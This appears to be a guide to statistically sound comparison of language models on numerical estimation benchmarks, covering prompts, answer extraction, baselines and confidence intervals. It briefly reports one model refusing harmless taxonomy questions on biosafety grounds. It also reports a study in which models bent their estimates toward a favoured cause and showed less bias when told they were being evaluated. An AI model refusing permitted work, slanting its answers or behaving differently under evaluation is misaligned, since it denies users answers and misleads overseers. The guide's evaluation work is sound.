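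Only two answers broke the rule outright, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. A subtler and more common fault was treating a genus and its family as the same size, which Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini sometimes did but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did not. Equal sizes can be correct, because some families contain a single genus, so DanRKAlex also read the models' reasoning. Claude Fable 5 is missing from the results because it refused the questions on biosafety grounds.

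The models gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for each group. In a second account of the test, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, DanRKAlex doubts that the models fully understood these terms, although none put the percentiles in reverse order. The test had only 54 questions per model, and DanRKAlex estimates that distinguishing Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000.

GPT-4o was the best calibrated on a single summary measure because it gave nearly the same confidence every time, and that confidence happened to match its overall accuracy. Confidence that barely varies doesn't help a user tell good answers from bad ones.

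Ranges can also be checked for consistency. A model's 95% range for a question should contain its 90% range, so coverage shouldn't fall when the level rises. On FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini's coverage fell from 63% at the 90% level to 59% at the 95% level. So on at least about 20 of the 500 questions, its 90% range contained the reference answer but its 95% range did not.

A tester can check whether a model's estimates are consistent by asking separately for the mass of a dog and of its head, a school's water use per day and per week, or the same mass in kilograms and in pounds. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate.

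## Deciding whether one model is better than another

Two testers can ask the same two models the same questions and still disagree about which model is better. This happened in *Probing LLM World Models*, where Chuang and colleagues introduced MARBLES, a set of 15 questions about how many marbles, M&Ms or US quarters fill each of five containers, including a shot glass and an Altoids tin. They measured every reference answer three times by hand. They asked each model every question 30 times and reduced the 30 answers to one estimate in several ways.

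The table shows the average percentage error over the 15 questions, written so that 1.00 means 100%.

| Estimate used | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 answers | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Most common of 30 answers | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| Mean of 30 answers | 1,587.59 | 1.29 |
| One answer from greedy decoding | 16.82 | 1.04 |

GPT-3.5 comes first with the median or the most common answer, but GPT-4 comes first with the mean or greedy decoding. Both models are long outdated, but the ranking of any two models can depend on the method in this way. To avoid picking a winner by accident, a tester should choose the dataset, the way of asking, the rules for reading answers, the score, the baselines and the statistical test, in that order, before looking at any results.

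### Fix the items and the model versions

Every model should be tested on the same file of items, because two papers can name the same dataset but use different questions. For example, VerbPhysics has an original version with leakage and a cleaned one, and studies of REALFP have scored 557, 556 or 529 questions. A mismatch usually shows up as a different number of items. Testers should remove any faulty items for all models before seeing any scores, because otherwise they may be tempted to find fault only with the items that a favoured model got wrong.

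Model names can also be misleading. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions. Before they ran the final test, Google had retired that model and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left 3.5 Flash out of the results. A tester who missed such a change could publish two scores for one model under two names. Nearly identical scores are a warning sign, and testers can check the exact model version that many services return with each reply.

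Each item also needs a reference answer that holds for the people it is about. Prices need a country and a year. Indian and American raters, for example, disagreed over the price of a suit. MARBLES has a similar limit, because many people outside the United States have never held a US quarter or an Altoids tin. For the human scores, Chuang and colleagues counted only guesses from people who knew both the object and the container well. They also had models forecast elections, and the models did worse on the 2025 German election than on the 2024 American one. If a model does badly on prices, the tester should check which country and currency it used.

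### Check for memorised items

The MARBLES answers have been public since 2025, so a recent model's training data may include the fact that 62 marbles fill a one-cup measure. A tester can check for this by writing new items of the same kind, for example by filling a mug with dried chickpeas and counting them. If one model leads on the published items but not on equally difficult new ones, it has probably memorised some of the published answers.

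Kelly and colleagues guard against memorisation by keeping 432 of their 544 prompts private. They chose the 112 public prompts to cover the same categories and levels of difficulty, and models rank almost exactly the same on them as on the full set. Anyone with access to the private prompts can therefore compare a model's public and private scores to check for memorisation.

Testers can also ask about events after the model's training data ends. Chuang and colleagues did this with FUTURE, a second set of 15 questions about quantities such as Ford's vehicle sales in 2024. Such questions lose their value once newer models have trained on later text, but testers can replace them with questions about a later year.

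### Fix how the model produces its answer

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Sampling picks a piece at random according to these probabilities, so repeated answers differ. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable piece, so it normally gives the same answer every time.

The greedy answer isn't necessarily the model's most probable number, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same number and greedy decoding follows only one. If that one contains a large mistake, no other answer offsets it. GPT-3.5's greedy error of 16.82 therefore depends on 15 single answers, and a few bad ones could account for most of it.

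The median is less affected by such mistakes than the mean, because it depends on the order of the answers and not on how extreme the largest one is. When Chuang and colleagues asked the model Mixtral-8x7B how many marbles fill a one-cup measure, it gave 30 different answers, from 0 to 73,384. The highest came from a calculation that used a volume of 3,844 cubic inches for the cup, when a US cup holds about 14. The median was 81, close to the true 62, and it would have been the same if the highest answer had been a billion. In contrast, the highest answer alone adds 2,446 to the mean.

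GPT-3.5's mean error of 1,587.59 probably has the same cause. Its standard error, which measures how much the average might vary by chance, is about 1,577, almost equal to the average. This happens when one of the 15 questions accounts for nearly all of the error. The error on that question would then be about 15 × 1,588, or 23,800 times the reference answer. If only one of the 30 answers caused it, that answer was about 700,000 times too high.

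The best way to combine answers depends on what the comparison is for. Most users see one answer, so scoring each sampled answer separately and averaging the errors better measures how well a model serves them. Taking the median answer suits a system that will ask each question many times, but how much combining answers helps depends on the models and the score. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the same questions to 14 other models, averaging the logarithms of 30 answers reduced the capped log error by 2.1% for the median model and by 21.7% for the model that gained most. Their cap already limits the effect of extreme answers, and they sampled with less randomness, so averaging had less error to correct.

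Many current models reason before they answer, and the user can set how much. This setting can change which model scores higher. On the strictest score in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 61.1% to 35.3% at low effort, but Sonnet led by 67.6% to 63.0% at the highest effort. Testers should use the settings that people would use in practice and report the average length or cost of an answer beside the score.

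### Fix the wording

Prompt wording can affect scores as much as the choice of model does. The table gives the average capped log error on REALFP for three of the six models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested with two prompts. The revised prompt told models to break the question into factors.

| Model | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.95 | 2.74 |
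| SmolLM3 3B | 2.79 | 2.40 |

Mistral is slightly ahead of Llama with the original prompt and behind it with the revised one. The 0.04 gap with the original prompt is too small to count, since the standard errors are about 0.07. A bigger danger is comparing models that were given different prompts. SmolLM3 is clearly better than Llama when both get the same prompt, but SmolLM3 with the original prompt (2.79) looks worse than Llama with the revised one (2.63).

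This mistake is easy to make when a study runs for months. Fortuna and Bertalanič hadn't recorded which prompt each run used, so they worked it out afterwards from the prompts' lengths, which differed by about 80 tokens. Saving the full text of every request avoids the problem.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change a model's estimate. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, made ten versions of each estimation question by translating it through several languages and back into English. They then measured how much of the variation in five models' answers came from real changes to the question, such as a different income, and how much came from wording alone. Real changes explained about 20% of the variation for the two smallest models and about 50% for the larger ones. But wording also affected the larger models more. A tester should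 therefore average over several wordings of each item, even with a capable model.

A model's estimate can also shift when the prompt says what depends on it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models nine Fermi questions, such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The prompt asked for the most accurate estimate but mentioned a bet. In one version, the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In another, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would favor the good cause half the time. The estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did 58% of the time.

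The shifts themselves were small. By the end of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was typically 12% above the threshold when a high answer helped the good cause, and 12% below it when a low answer did. Each is a log error of about 0.05, which would hardly matter in a test where models are typically off by a factor of two but could decide a close comparison.

Betley and colleagues also found that telling models the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models they tried. The instructions Anthropic's chat app gives Claude often reduced it greatly too. A model can therefore answer differently in an app than through an API, so the tester should use the same access method for every item. Prompts should leave out stakes, opinions and expected answers unless the test is about their effects.

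### Decide whether models may search or calculate

A model that can search the web may look up a dog's mass instead of estimating it, and may find the page with the reference answers. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't correct wrong assumptions. Either tool is reasonable in a test of how well a complete system answers questions, but scores with tools shouldn't be compared with scores without them.

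Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, and the people who provided the human baseline also worked without calculators or web searches. Telling a model in the prompt not to use a tool is unreliable, so the tester should disable the tool in the settings and check the record of tool calls. If there is no record, citations or unexpectedly precise values in the answers suggest that the model searched.

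### Write the rules for reading answers

Models often surround a number with explanation, and a program or another model has to find it. Betley and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this, with the following rules:

- If the text clearly ends with one best estimate, record it as a plain number. "2.5 million" becomes 2,500,000.
- If the final answer is a range, record it as unknown.
- If the model names a best guess but goes on reasoning without settling on a final answer, record it as unknown.
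- If it is unclear which number is final, record it as unknown.
- For questions about durations, convert the answer to whole days. "6 months" becomes 183 days and "48 hours" becomes 2.

These rules stop the reader from picking a convenient number out of a long answer. The last rule suits a question whose answer runs to millions of days, but under it a concert would last 0 days, so everyday durations need seconds or minutes.

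Answers can be misread even when the rules are clear. The question about durations asked for an answer in days, but the model that extracted the answers was given only the reply. When the reply was a bare number, the extraction model often recorded the answer as unknown because the unit was missing. This penalises the models that follow instructions most closely. Including the question and its unit in the extraction prompt would prevent the error.

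A scoring program can also record a refusal as an estimate. When Chuang and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for Tesla's revenue in early 2024, 9 of the 30 responses included a disclaimer that the model couldn't know, and then gave 0 as the final answer. A cluster of zeros in the results is a sign of this error.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's first program for extracting answers sometimes took the last number in the text, even if it wasn't the answer, and misread numbers written like 3 × 10⁵. They replaced the program and rescored everything. A tester can find such mistakes by comparing 50 or 100 random answers per model with the numbers the program extracted, and by checking the most extreme errors and a sample of the rejected answers.

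### Count failures instead of dropping them

Even with the rules in place, some answers will have no number. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B declines the 30 hardest and gets 49 of the other 70 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 49 |
| Share of answered questions | 60% | 70% |
| Share of all questions | 60% | 49% |

Dropping the failures makes model B look ten points better than model A, even though B answered 11 fewer questions correctly. Readers can spot the problem by comparing the number of scored answers for each model.

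Betley and colleagues dropped refusals, ranges and other answers without a single number. This matters less in their study because they compared each model with itself under different conditions. Asking again until the model gives a number also hides failures. Chuang and colleagues tried up to three more times when they couldn't read an answer, and Kunievsky and Evans made up to 125 attempts to collect 25 valid ones. Retries are acceptable if every model is allowed the same number and the researchers report how often each model needed them.

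Thawani and colleagues wrote "NA" instead of a score when a model produced no valid number for at least half of the examples. This avoids publishing a misleading average, but readers also need to know the failure rates of the models that did receive scores.

Kelly and colleagues treat failures more transparently. They count refusals, answers that hit the length limit and technical errors as wrong, then show how the scores would change if all of them had been right. Claude Opus 5.5 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% on the strictest score. Only three pairs of adjacent models in the ranking of 18 would swap places, so the treatment of failures hardly affects the ranking. A capped score allows the same check for estimates.

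### Choose the score and work out the baselines

The choice of score can reverse a ranking, as it did with NumBERT and ELMo, so testers should choose a score that fits their question. MARBLES uses percentage error, which penalises overestimates more than underestimates. All 14 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested on the MARBLES questions tended to guess too high, so a log error would be fairer.

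The MARBLES scores mean little without baselines. A program that answered 0 to every question would have an error of 1.00, the same as GPT-4's with the median. Always answering 24 would give an error of 0.65, almost as good as GPT-3.5's 0.64. Picking 24 requires knowing the answers, but even a rounder guess of 50 gives 0.72. GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 knows more about containers.

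The questions in FUTURE include the previous year's figure, so the obvious baseline is to repeat it, which gives an average error of 0.09 over the 15 questions. With the median of 30 answers, seven of the nine models tested scored close to the baseline, between 0.08 and 0.10. These scores therefore don't show that the models reasoned carefully about each quantity, though they may have.

### Report masses, prices and durations separately

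A single average over different kinds of quantity depends on how many items of each kind the dataset contains. If model A has an LMAE of 0.20 on masses and 0.50 on prices, and model B has 0.30 on both, then on a dataset of only masses and prices, A has the lower average only when more than two-thirds of the items are masses.

| Dataset | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 masses, 20 prices | 0.26 | 0.30 |
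| 20 masses, 80 prices | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Model A scores higher on one dataset and model B on the other, though neither model has changed. Similarly, in Kunievsky and Evans's study, Llama 70B's answers depended most on real changes to the question in health and transport, while Gemma 27B's did in logistics, personal finance and social planning. The tester should report a score for each category and, if an overall score is necessary, choose the weights in advance.

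### Separate one right answer from reliable answers

An average also hides whether a model fails on the same questions every time or occasionally on many. Kelly and colleagues tested this with 136 groups of four closely related prompts, which are mostly about images, puzzles and simple procedures rather than everyday quantities. Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers were right, the estimated chance that four answers would all be right is

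c/6 × (c − 1)/5 × (c − 2)/4 × (c − 3)/3.

When five of a model's six answers to a prompt are right, one answer picked at random is right 83% of the time, but four picked from the six are all right only 33% of the time. A group's score is the product of the results for its four prompts, so it estimates the chance that all 16 answers are right.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
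| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points on a single try but 29.4 points when all 16 answers to a prompt must be right. If Astra's errors had been scattered at random over all its answers, it would have got all 16 right on only about 70% of prompts. It did better than that because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts, which it nearly always got wrong.

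The researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary questions. A tester could apply the same method to everyday quantities by asking for a dog's mass in four wordings, four times each, and giving credit only if all 16 estimates are within a factor of three of the reference answer. This score matters most when someone will use the answers without checking them.

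### Give an interval for each score

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be somewhat higher or lower than 60%. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy p for which a result of 60% would be unsurprising, meaning no more than z standard errors away:

|0.60 − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the formula that *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, uses for its error bars. If a is the observed accuracy, then

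interval = [a + z²/(2n) ± z√((a(1 − a) + z²/(4n))/n)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 60 right answers out of 100, this is

(0.60 + 0.019 ± 1.96 × 0.04996) / 1.038 = (0.619 ± 0.098) / 1.038,

or 0.50 to 0.69.

Thawani and colleagues say they use the Wilson interval, but they print the simpler normal formula, a ± z√(a(1 − a)/n). For 60 out of 100, the normal formula gives an interval of 0.50 to 0.70, while Wilson gives 0.50 to 0.69. On their set of 510 everyday facts, the two formulas' results differ by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusions.

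The choice of interval formula matters on small tests. If a model gets 15 out of 15 right, the normal formula gives an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which implies that the model can never make a mistake. The Wilson interval runs from 0.80 to 1.00. With 14 right, the normal formula gives an impossible upper end of 1.06. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares methods on simulated and real results, also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores.

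### Compare the models item by item

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two models that answered the same questions. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 right and model B gets 50.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 48 | 12 |
| A wrong | 2 | 38 |

Models A and B disagree on only 14 of the 100 items. A is right on 12 of these and B on 2, so A's accuracy is 10 points higher. The standard error of this difference is √((s − d²)/n), where d is the difference in accuracy, s is the share of items on which the models disagree, and n is the number of items. This gives √((0.14 − 0.01)/100) = 0.036 and an interval of 3 to 17 points, which excludes zero. The models' Wilson intervals overlap, and treating the two scores as unrelated gives a wider interval for the difference, from −4 to 24 points.

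This paired comparison works because some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting the scores on each question removes that shared difficulty. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can detect differences several times smaller at the same level of confidence. Pairing helps less if the models tend to miss different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores.

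For estimates such as masses and prices, a tester can get a paired interval by resampling the items, a method called the bootstrap:

1. For each item, average the sizes of model A's log errors over its answers, do the same for model B, and subtract.
2. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. Average their differences.
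3. Repeat the second step 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the test favours one model. If it includes zero, the tester should report that the test didn't show which model is better, not that the models are equally good.

### Resample items, not answers

A model's repeated answers to one question should not be counted as separate items, because they share most of their error. On MARBLES, Fortuna and Bertalanič put the shared proportion at 0.763 for the median model. By the formula for averaging repeated answers, 30 answers to one question then carry about as much information as 1.3 independent answers, and the 450 answers to all 15 questions carry about as much as 20. A confidence interval that treated all 450 as independent would be nearly five times too narrow.

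Related questions cause the same problem. MARBLES has only five containers, so a model that is wrong about the size of a Starbucks cup will probably get three questions wrong. The tester should draw whole groups of related questions in the second step of the bootstrap. Kelly and colleagues do this with their groups of four prompts, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, has a function for it.

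Intervals that are too narrow seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation programs report standard errors 40–60% too small. If so, a stated 95% interval contains the true value only about 57–76% of the time.

### Why 15 questions settle little

The published standard errors for MARBLES are large enough that the reversal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be due to chance. With the median, GPT-3.5 is ahead by 0.36, with a rough 95% interval of −0.14 to 0.86 for the difference. With greedy decoding, GPT-4 is ahead by 15.8, with an interval of about −10 to 41. Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows which model is better. A paired comparison might narrow the intervals, but Fortuna and Bertalanič are right to draw no conclusions from these 15 questions alone.

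A tester can estimate the necessary number of items in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 95% level, a paired test needs about

n = 7.84 × s² / d²

items, where s is now the standard deviation of the differences between the models on single items. If s is 0.5 orders of magnitude, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 196 items. With 15 items, the smallest difference that the test would reliably detect is 0.36, which means one model's errors are typically 2.3 times as large a factor as the other's. A small pilot test can supply a rough value for s.

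Comparing many models also makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level. Holm's method, which *evalci* offers, corrects for this by adjusting each pair's p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

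Fortuna and Bertalanič used this correction when they tested six changes to their prompts. Giving each model in a team a different template for breaking down the question lowered the error by 0.10 orders of magnitude, with a p-value of 0.022. The correction raised the p-value to 0.089, above the usual limit of 0.05, so they didn't count the improvement as established.

### What a report must state

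Other people can only compare their scores with a published one if the report gives:

- the dataset version, the number of items and any items left out
- the exact model versions, test dates and reasoning settings, and whether the models could search or calculate
- the full prompts, the number of answers per item and how the tester combined them
- the rules for reading answers, and each model's number of refusals, ranges and unreadable replies
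- the formula for the score, including units and the base of any logarithm, with results for each category
- the score of a trivial baseline on the same items
- the paired difference between the models, with an interval from resampling items, and the number of comparisons made
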